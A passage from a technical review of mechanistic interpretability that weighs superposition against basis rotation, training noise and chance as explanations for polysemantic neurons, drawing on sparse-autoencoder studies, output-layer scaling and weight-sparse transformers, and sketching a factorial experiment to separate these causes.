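The comparison across model sizes only partly supports the capacity explanation. Larger models have more neurons, so features that share neurons in smaller models might each get their own. On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, especially for programming languages and facts about people. But the number changed little for compound words and parts of speech, and for some simple properties of the text it was lowest in the smallest models.

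Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may divide a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might represent all-caps text with one neuron, while a larger one uses separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. If the number of features grows with the number of neurons in this way, a wider model can still have too few neurons to give each feature its own.

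### Sparse autoencoders, PCA and ICA

Probes can only find features that someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders learn directions without a predefined list of features, and researchers can compare them with principal component analysis (PCA) and standard independent component analysis (ICA), which both return at most $m$ directions. PCA chooses orthogonal directions by variance. ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and these need not be orthogonal.

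This comparison tests whether rotation alone explains why single neurons respond to unrelated features. If it did, some set of $m$ directions would describe every feature, and further directions would correspond to no new features.

However, PCA can fail to find the feature directions. In the 45-degree code for French and dogs, the neurons have the values $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If the two features are independent and have equal variance, the two neurons also have equal variance, and their covariance is zero. The activations then have the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish the feature directions from any others.

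ICA can find them, because sparse features have a high kurtosis and mixtures of them have a lower one. For two independent features with variance 1 and kurtosis $k$, the kurtosis along a direction at an angle $\phi$ from the first feature is

$$3 + (k - 3)(\cos^4\phi + \sin^4\phi)$$

On/off features with $p \approx 0.08$ have $k = 11$, so the kurtosis is 11 along either feature direction and 7 halfway between them. An algorithm that searches for the highest kurtosis therefore recovers the features. This makes it more informative when a sparse autoencoder beats ICA than when it beats PCA.

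In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of small Pythia models. They scored the interpretability of the learned directions with Bills and colleagues' method, which tests automatically generated explanations. In the early layers, the learned directions scored well above the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by PCA and ICA. The advantage shrank with depth. By the fifth of six layers, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer there was little difference.

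Rotation alone therefore cannot easily explain the early layers, which agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' view that superposition is strongest there. The scores provide no such evidence against rotation alone in the last layers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features there may be harder to explain from the input because they relate more closely to the output.

But a sparse autoencoder differs from ICA in its encoder as well as its number of directions. The encoder's bias and ReLU set weak activations to zero, which can make a direction's behaviour easier to describe. In a second experiment, Cunningham and colleagues tested the directions without relying on explanations. They changed selected directions in a model whose task was to identify who was receiving something in a sentence, and measured how far this moved its answer towards a different name. They needed to change fewer sparse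 autoencoder directions than principal components for the same effect. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty also did worse, so having many directions was not enough by itself.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared learned directions mainly with neurons, using a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They analysed a dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail. A person rated how clear, specific and consistent an explanation each direction or neuron allowed, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the learned directions and 0 for the neurons.

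Rotation could in principle produce such a gap, but this MLP used a ReLU. In an idealised ReLU layer, features with orthogonal directions cannot share a neuron, as explained under basis rotation. If the learned directions are close to the model's features, the mixed neurons are evidence that these features overlap. The size of the dictionary also suggests that 512 neurons carry thousands of features, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a packing degree above 1.

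### Why a better dictionary need not match the features

Researchers choose the number of directions in a dictionary before training it. A dictionary's accuracy and interpretability show that its directions are useful for describing the activations, but a larger dictionary can score higher on both measures even if the layer has no more features.

Two neurons with one feature each are enough to show this. Let neuron 1 represent French and neuron 2 mentions of dogs, with both features on or off. A dictionary with the two feature directions reconstructs every activation vector exactly. Now add a third direction, $(0.71, 0.71)$, for French texts that mention a dog. The following encoder also reconstructs every vector exactly:

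$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1), \qquad a_3 = 1.41\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

| Text | Activation vector | Coefficients, two directions | Their sum | Coefficients, three directions | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | $(1, 0)$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| English, with a dog | $(0, 1)$ | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| French, with a dog | $(1, 1)$ | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

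The sparse autoencoder's loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients, so the larger dictionary has a lower loss whenever some texts have both features. Its three directions also each have a clear meaning, yet the layer stores only two orthogonal features in two neurons. A circular feature, such as the one Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week, creates a similar problem. It occupies two dimensions, but a dictionary can place any number of directions around it.

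Bricken and colleagues saw directions divide this way when they enlarged their dictionaries. With 512 directions, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that encoded ordinary text. These may be three features that the smaller dictionary had merged, or three parts of one feature. We can't tell which from the number of directions, and Bricken and colleagues doubt that a layer has a single correct number of features.

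Larger dictionaries also fail to separate some meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa examined sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 directions. For a typical ambiguous word, 18% to 33% of the active directions responded similarly to both meanings. The larger dictionary did no better than the smaller one, and in layer 8 the share was 22% for the larger and 18% for the smaller.

One direction from the smaller dictionary failed to distinguish the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Its automatically generated label described it as responding to intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but it was active on 47.5% of the inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. Its failure to distinguish meanings does not establish this, because a direction active on nearly half of all inputs could track something unrelated to any particular word. Under either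 interpretation, it is a poor candidate for one of GPT-2's features.

Sparse autoencoders can score highly without learned features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), discussed by Shi and colleagues, found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Overlap in the output layer

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used these tokens as a ready-made list of features and asked whether the overlap between the token vectors could explain why larger models make better predictions.

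They began with the toy autoencoder, using weight decay to control how many features it stored. When superposition is weak, the layer stores about $m$ of the most frequent features and drops the rest, so the loss comes from the features it leaves out. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-a}$, with $a$ above 1, this part of the loss is roughly

$$\sum_{i > m} i^{-a} \approx \frac{m^{-(a-1)}}{a - 1}$$

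How fast the loss falls with width then depends on the data. For example, if $a = 1.5$, the loss would fall only as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

When superposition is strong, the layer stores all the features and the loss comes from interference. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are random directions of length 1. The squared projections of $v$ onto any $m$ orthogonal axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages $1/m$. Taking $u$ as one of the axes gives

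$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot v)^2\big] = \frac{1}{m}$$

Doubling the width therefore halves the average squared overlap. In the toy models with strong superposition, the loss also fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu, Liu and Gore then measured the token vectors in several families of open language models, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen, with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models gave vectors of substantial length to rare as well as common tokens, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted the models' loss with the formula

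$$L(m) = \frac{c}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $L_0$ is the part of the loss that greater width cannot remove. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.9, close to the predicted value of 1.

The agreement supports strong superposition in the output layer, but some overlap is unavoidable. GPT-2's smallest version has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, so its token vectors must overlap however training arranges them. The more informative findings are that the models still represent rare tokens and that the loss falls at about the predicted rate. But wider models usually also have more layers, so it is hard to attribute the fall in loss to width alone.

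The result is also weak evidence about neurons in the middle of a model. Tokens are known and only one comes next in any given text, much as only one word pair can end at each position, whereas the features of an MLP layer are unknown and several can be active at once. The output matrix also reads from the residual stream, where polysemantic coordinates can have a different cause from overlapping vectors.

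### A working assumption and an open hypothesis

Many researchers treat superposition as the default explanation for polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call polysemanticity a consequence of superposition and argue that attempts to remove superposition, such as SoLU, will probably either hide it or make models less competitive. Ait Hou and Hwa criticise the standard measures of polysemanticity because researchers use them as if they measured superposition.

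*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, first attributes polysemantic neurons to limits on what a layer can represent and to superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues are more cautious when they later discuss the evidence, and write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They give three reasons: polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, dictionary learning can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition, and Lecomte and colleagues produced polysemantic neurons in a layer with enough room for every feature.

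The cautious reading fits the evidence better. Barez and colleagues' main evidence for superposition is that sparse autoencoders find directions that are more interpretable than neurons, and that changing some of these directions alters a model's behaviour. A rotated code would have such directions too. The evidence is stronger in early layers, where learned directions did better than ICA and groups of neurons could identify word pairs, but even this is more evidence that features share neurons than that they outnumber them. Arora and colleagues also recently found small circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which weakens the case for treating neurons as hopelessly mixed.

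Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features is meant for comparing networks, so it cannot be used as a packing degree. Calculating a packing degree requires knowing the features themselves, which researchers can usually only estimate in a trained network.

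## Why the share of each cause has not been measured

Even a reliable packing degree would show only that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, not how many of its polysemantic neurons result from this and how many from rotation, noise or chance. Shi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had measured the relative contributions of rotation, noise and superposition in a trained model. No later measurement is known.

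Without a measurement of each cause's share, researchers default to different explanations. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats polysemanticity as a consequence of the freedom to change basis in a linear layer. The paper acknowledges that nonlinear activation functions somewhat favor concentrating meaning in individual neurons, but not enough to remove every polysemantic neuron. Many other papers assume that networks have too few neurons to give each feature its own.

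To measure each cause's share, researchers would need to know the layer's features and have a reliable way to count polysemantic neurons. They would also need a rule for dividing that count among the causes, because several can act on the same neuron.

### Unknown features

If researchers knew all the feature directions, they could check whether the features that share a neuron also overlap. But in a trained network they estimate the directions with sparse autoencoders, and a good score for an autoencoder does not guarantee that its estimates are good.

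Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built activation vectors with 100 coordinates from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 learned directions. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four kinds reconstructed the activations about equally well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. However, three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the frequent ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43%.

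They also trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Some autoencoders could learn any directions, while others were restricted, for example by keeping the cosine similarity between each direction and its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
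| Detecting a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A cosine limit of 0.8 still leaves considerable room to learn. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Autoencoders with fixed random directions did worse, reconstructing 0.58 of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. A dictionary can pass these tests without its directions being the network's features, which makes it difficult to measure each cause's share.

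Better training would not necessarily solve this, because the best available dictionary can itself be polysemantic. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, showed this in May 2026. They call the average number of active directions the rate and the average squared error the distortion. For $n$ learned directions $v_k$ and true feature directions $w_i$, they define the dictionary's polysemanticity as

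$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \max_i \cos^2(v_k, w_i)\Big)$$

$P$ is 0 if every learned direction lies along a single feature. A direction halfway between two orthogonal features contributes 1/2 to the sum. Requiring a lower $P$ never reduces the rate needed for a given distortion and often raises it.

This is because some features tend to occur together. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of texts and appear together in 8%, while dogs appear in 10%, and a dictionary has room for only two directions. If it represents umbrellas and dogs, it misses rain in 10% of texts, for an average error of 0.10. If it has one direction for rain and umbrellas combined and one for dogs, it makes errors only when rain or an umbrella appears alone, for an average error of 0.04. The combined direction gives a lower error than leaving out rain whenever umbrellas appear more often with rain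 than without it.

The calculation assumes that features are on or off and orthogonal, and that the dictionary reconstructs each one completely or not at all. Mencattini and colleagues found the same trade-off in autoencoders trained on 20 artificial features in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be orthogonal. A larger dictionary could represent rain and umbrellas separately, but a limit on the number of active directions would still favor combining them, because the combination uses one active direction instead of two.

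Like the extra direction for French texts that mention a dog, a combined direction can make a rotated code look like superposition.

### Uncertain counts of meanings

Researchers usually count a neuron's meanings by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested how much these inputs reveal about a neuron. The study used the final layer of BERT, an early language model, and 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

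The researchers chose neurons and directions at random and, for each one, collected the ten sentences from one source that activated it most strongly. For comparison, they also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Origin of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
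| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sample | 29 | 14% |

With so few sets, the experiment could have missed a real advantage of 15 percentage points for neurons over random directions. The neurons were also coordinates of BERT's residual stream, where there is less reason to expect features to align with individual coordinates than in an MLP's hidden layer. Even so, top examples alone are weak evidence of what a neuron represents.

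The choice of text also affected the patterns. The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four sources. A researcher who used only one source could therefore call a neuron monosemantic even though it would look polysemantic across all four.

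Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so extreme sentences resemble one another, as extreme images do.

Words with several senses also distort the count. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much a shared word makes activations overlap, and they also classified individual neurons. They called a neuron sense-blind if its average activations for a word's two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation, and sense-selective if they differed by more than two standard deviations.

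In GPT-2, they separately identified neurons that responded reliably to a particular word, without using sense labels. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. A classifier that used sense-blind neurons identified the intended sense 41.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for sense-selective neurons. Both groups identified the word itself about 85% of the time. This is good evidence that some apparently polysemantic neurons are word detectors. The correction that reclassified up to about a tenth of GPT-2's flagged neurons covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, so the true proportion could be higher.

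Automated scores have not settled the count either. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine common measures on published sparse autoencoders for Gemma, reasoning that the lowest achievable polysemanticity cannot rise when a dictionary is allowed a higher rate and more distortion. The standard score for automatic explanations put 89% of the relevant pairs of autoencoders in the wrong order, compared with 50% by chance. The best measure got 35% wrong. This test is suggestive at most, because the reasoning applies to the best dictionary for each rate and distortion, and a trained autoencoder may be far from the best.

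### Causes that do not add up

Suppose that researchers solved both problems and could count polysemantic neurons exactly. They might still be unable to say what share noise causes. In this invented example, they train a wide and a narrow layer on the same features, each with and without noise:

| | Without noise | With noise | Increase due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide layer | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
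| Narrow layer | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

Adding noise and narrowing the layer together raise the proportion of polysemantic neurons by 60 percentage points, from 10% to 70%. If the researchers add noise first, noise accounts for 10 points and narrowing for 50. If they narrow the layer first, each accounts for 30. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

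Averaging over the two orders gives 20 points to noise and 40 to narrowing. This average, called the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention, but it applies only to the two widths and noise levels that the researchers chose. Measured as a ratio, the effect of noise is nearly the same in both layers, because noise multiplies the proportion by 2 in the wide layer and by 1.75 in the narrow one. But ratios combine by multiplication, so they do not divide the 60 points into shares.

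The same difficulty applies to individual neurons. Suppose training noise and a shortage of neurons would each be enough to make a certain neuron polysemantic. Removing only one of them would leave it polysemantic, so a test that removes one cause at a time would attribute the effect to neither.

Ait Hou and Hwa faced this problem when they divided the overlap between activations into a part due to the word and a part due to its meaning, which works only if the two effects add together. They found that the interaction, the part that does not add, was below 0.04 in every model. In Llama-2-70B, however, the average overlap was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. If they measured the interaction on the same scale, it could be almost as large as the 0.041 difference between the two.

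The three explanations that Bereska and Gavves list are also of different kinds. Basis rotation is a geometry, noise is a training pressure that can produce several geometries, and capacity-driven superposition is a geometry caused by a shortage of neurons. The four-neuron code with different sign patterns fits both rotation and noise. Counting its neurons under only one of them would be arbitrary, and counting them under both would make the shares add up to more than 100%.

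The share of each geometry would be easier to define than the share of each cause. If the features were known, researchers could count the polysemantic neurons that carry features with orthogonal directions and those that carry features with overlapping ones. These counts would not explain why training produced those directions.

### Predictions and tests

The explanations predict different results when researchers change a network. The last column gives examples of networks on which researchers have tried each test.

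| Test | Basis rotation | Training noise | Shortage of neurons | Chance sharing | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer | No reduction in polysemantic neurons | Fewer, once each feature has room for its own set of neurons | Fewer, if the number of features stays the same | Fewer, in proportion to $1/m$ | Toy networks, AlexNet, small language models |
| Remove the noise | No change | Fewer | Little change | No change, unless noise concentrates the features | Small parity networks and an image autoencoder, with no count of polysemantic neurons |
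| Change the random seed | Different mixtures | Different sets of neurons for each feature | Different neurons, but similar features overlap | Different features share neurons | Two different language models, not two seeds of one |
| Strengthen the privileged basis | Fewer | Little change while the noise remains | Mixing remains or the loss rises | Little change | Transformers with SoLU |
| Measure the overlap of feature directions | None | Depends on the signs of the weights | Unavoidable | Opposite directions in the toy model | Toy networks and the token vectors of language models |

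Few of these tests isolate one cause. Widening the layer should reduce polysemanticity whether the cause is noise, a shortage of neurons or chance. Changing the seed distinguishes chance from a shortage only if how often features occur, and occur together, largely determines which ones overlap. The recurring overlaps in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small fit that assumption, but the two models differ in more than their seeds.

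The most direct test for rotation is to measure how much the feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a simple experiment by Stevinson and colleagues in which a linear layer passes its activations to a classifier. The learned directions became orthogonal when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. This is the expected result if a shortage of dimensions causes overlap, but the experiment examined directions, which need not line up with neurons in a linear layer.

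Widening a language model has had a weaker effect on its neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. They scored 100 neurons from each of four models by how well automatic descriptions predicted when the neurons were active. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Neurons in each MLP layer | Neurons allowed to be active | Score |
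|---|---|---|
| 256 | All | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | All | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | All | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the layers 32 times wider raised the score by about 0.1, and limiting the number of active neurons raised it by a further 0.2. Either 8,192 neurons were still too few, or something other than a shortage of neurons kept them responding to unrelated features. A low score can also mean that a neuron responds to one thing that is hard to describe, so these scores are not enough to distinguish between the possibilities.

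### A factorial experiment

Separating the causes would take a factorial experiment, which trains a network under every combination of the conditions of interest. One version could vary three factors:

- width, with either fewer neurons than features or several times as many;
- dropout, at a rate of either 0 or 0.1;
- the hidden layer's activation function, either linear, which leaves the basis unprivileged, or ReLU.

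This gives eight combinations, or 40 networks if each is trained with five seeds. The researchers would generate the training data from a fixed list of features, so that a wider layer could not represent new ones. After training, they would record how many features each neuron responds to and calculate the inner products between the feature directions. They could then compare the effect of dropout in wide and narrow layers to see whether dropout and width interact.

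Repeating the experiment with different seeds would show how much the outcome varies by chance, but it would not remove that variation. To remove it, the researchers could train a second group of networks in which each feature starts with a stronger weight on its own neuron. In the narrow layers, some features would still have to share neurons, so the researchers would need a fixed rule for assigning them. The second group would double the number of networks to 80.

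For small networks, computing power is not a serious obstacle. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained 35 language models on about 4.9 billion tokens each, roughly 170 billion in total, and 80 such models would take about 390 billion. But real text does not come with a list of features, so researchers would also have to estimate them, with sparse autoencoders, for example. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each autoencoder. At that rate, one autoencoder for each of five layers in 80 models would take 4,800 GPU-hours, though smaller models should need less. The result would still depend on whether the autoencoders found the right features.

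For a large language model, the experiment would take about 80 times as much compute as training the model once. Training a single network and altering it afterward would take far less, but it would not measure each cause's share, because factors such as dropout act while the features are forming. Switching off dropout after training does not remove the redundancy it produced.

The 35 models come closest to such an experiment. They cover every combination of seven widths and five limits on the number of active neurons, including no limit. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina found that the two factors had nearly separate effects on the loss, which was roughly proportional to

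$$M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of neurons allowed to be active. This describes how well the models predict text. Their effects on polysemanticity could still interact, and scores for only four models are too few to tell. The models also share one seed, and the experiment did not vary noise. All 35 are public, so other researchers could score the rest without training anything.

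### Interventions that change several causes

Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a consequence of architectures that permit it, not as an inevitable property of deep networks. If so, changing the architecture is a natural way to test the explanation, but most such changes affect more than one possible cause.

To show how a shortage of neurons produces polysemantic ones, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer with 8,192, of which only eight could be active at once. About 20 neurons in the smaller layer carried most of the response to any one neuron in the larger layer. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 neurons in the larger one. One neuron in the smaller layer responded to body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns.

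The experiment is valuable because the original features were learned from text and the researchers knew what they were. But the smaller layer was narrower and also had no limit on active neurons. In the comparison of full models, neurons were hard to describe without that limit even in a layer of 8,192. An imitation with 8,192 neurons and no limit would help to separate the effect of width from the effect of removing the limit. The figure of 150 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if 8,192 neurons each spread over 20 of 1,024, the average neuron in the smaller layer must receive contributions from 160.

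Splitting neurons has the same problem. Shi and colleagues describe work by Kong and colleagues, who divided each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights constant. Measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose. But splitting both widened the network and gave each neuron fewer inputs to mix. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, so the improvement did not depend much on separating particular features.

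OpenAI's weight-sparse models, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, combine even more changes. They were trained on Python code, and in the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss.

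The design affects every proposed cause of polysemanticity:

- The researchers can make a model wider without adding nonzero weights, which eases a shortage of neurons.
- Zeros in the weight matrices privilege the neuron axes.
- Each neuron has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a feature redundantly over many neurons.
- Only one activation in four can be nonzero, which encourages features to concentrate and could change which of them share a neuron by chance.

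The smaller circuits could result from any of these changes or from several together. Varying one setting at a time does not fully separate their effects. When the researchers enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, each neuron also had fewer connections. When they made the weights sparser, activity in the residual stream also became concentrated in fewer coordinates, although they had not restricted it directly.

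The paper also reports that with sparser weights, a model could have more active neurons before its features became polysemantic. This looks like an interaction, because the effect of limiting activations seems to depend on how sparse the weights are, just as the effect of noise depends on width in the invented example.

Redundancy and superposition can be hard to tell apart even in these small circuits. In one circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested, the researchers merged several components that seemed to do the same job. They warn that this can hide superposition, though they thought it harmless here. Components that behave alike on one task may behave differently on other text.

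A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain single weights far more often in weight-sparse transformers than in dense ones. This extends the result from neurons to the connections between them, but the sparse and dense models still differ in the same several ways at once.

A factorial experiment with weight-sparse models would also take a lot of computation, because these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability. Even so, some of their neurons remain polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The OpenAI researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that the layers are still too narrow, since they have thousands of neurons while large sparse autoencoders have millions of directions. Widening the layers while keeping the number of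 connections per neuron fixed could test the second possibility. If the mixing disappeared, that would suggest a shortage of neurons had caused it, provided that chance collisions, which also become rarer with width, were too few to explain the change.
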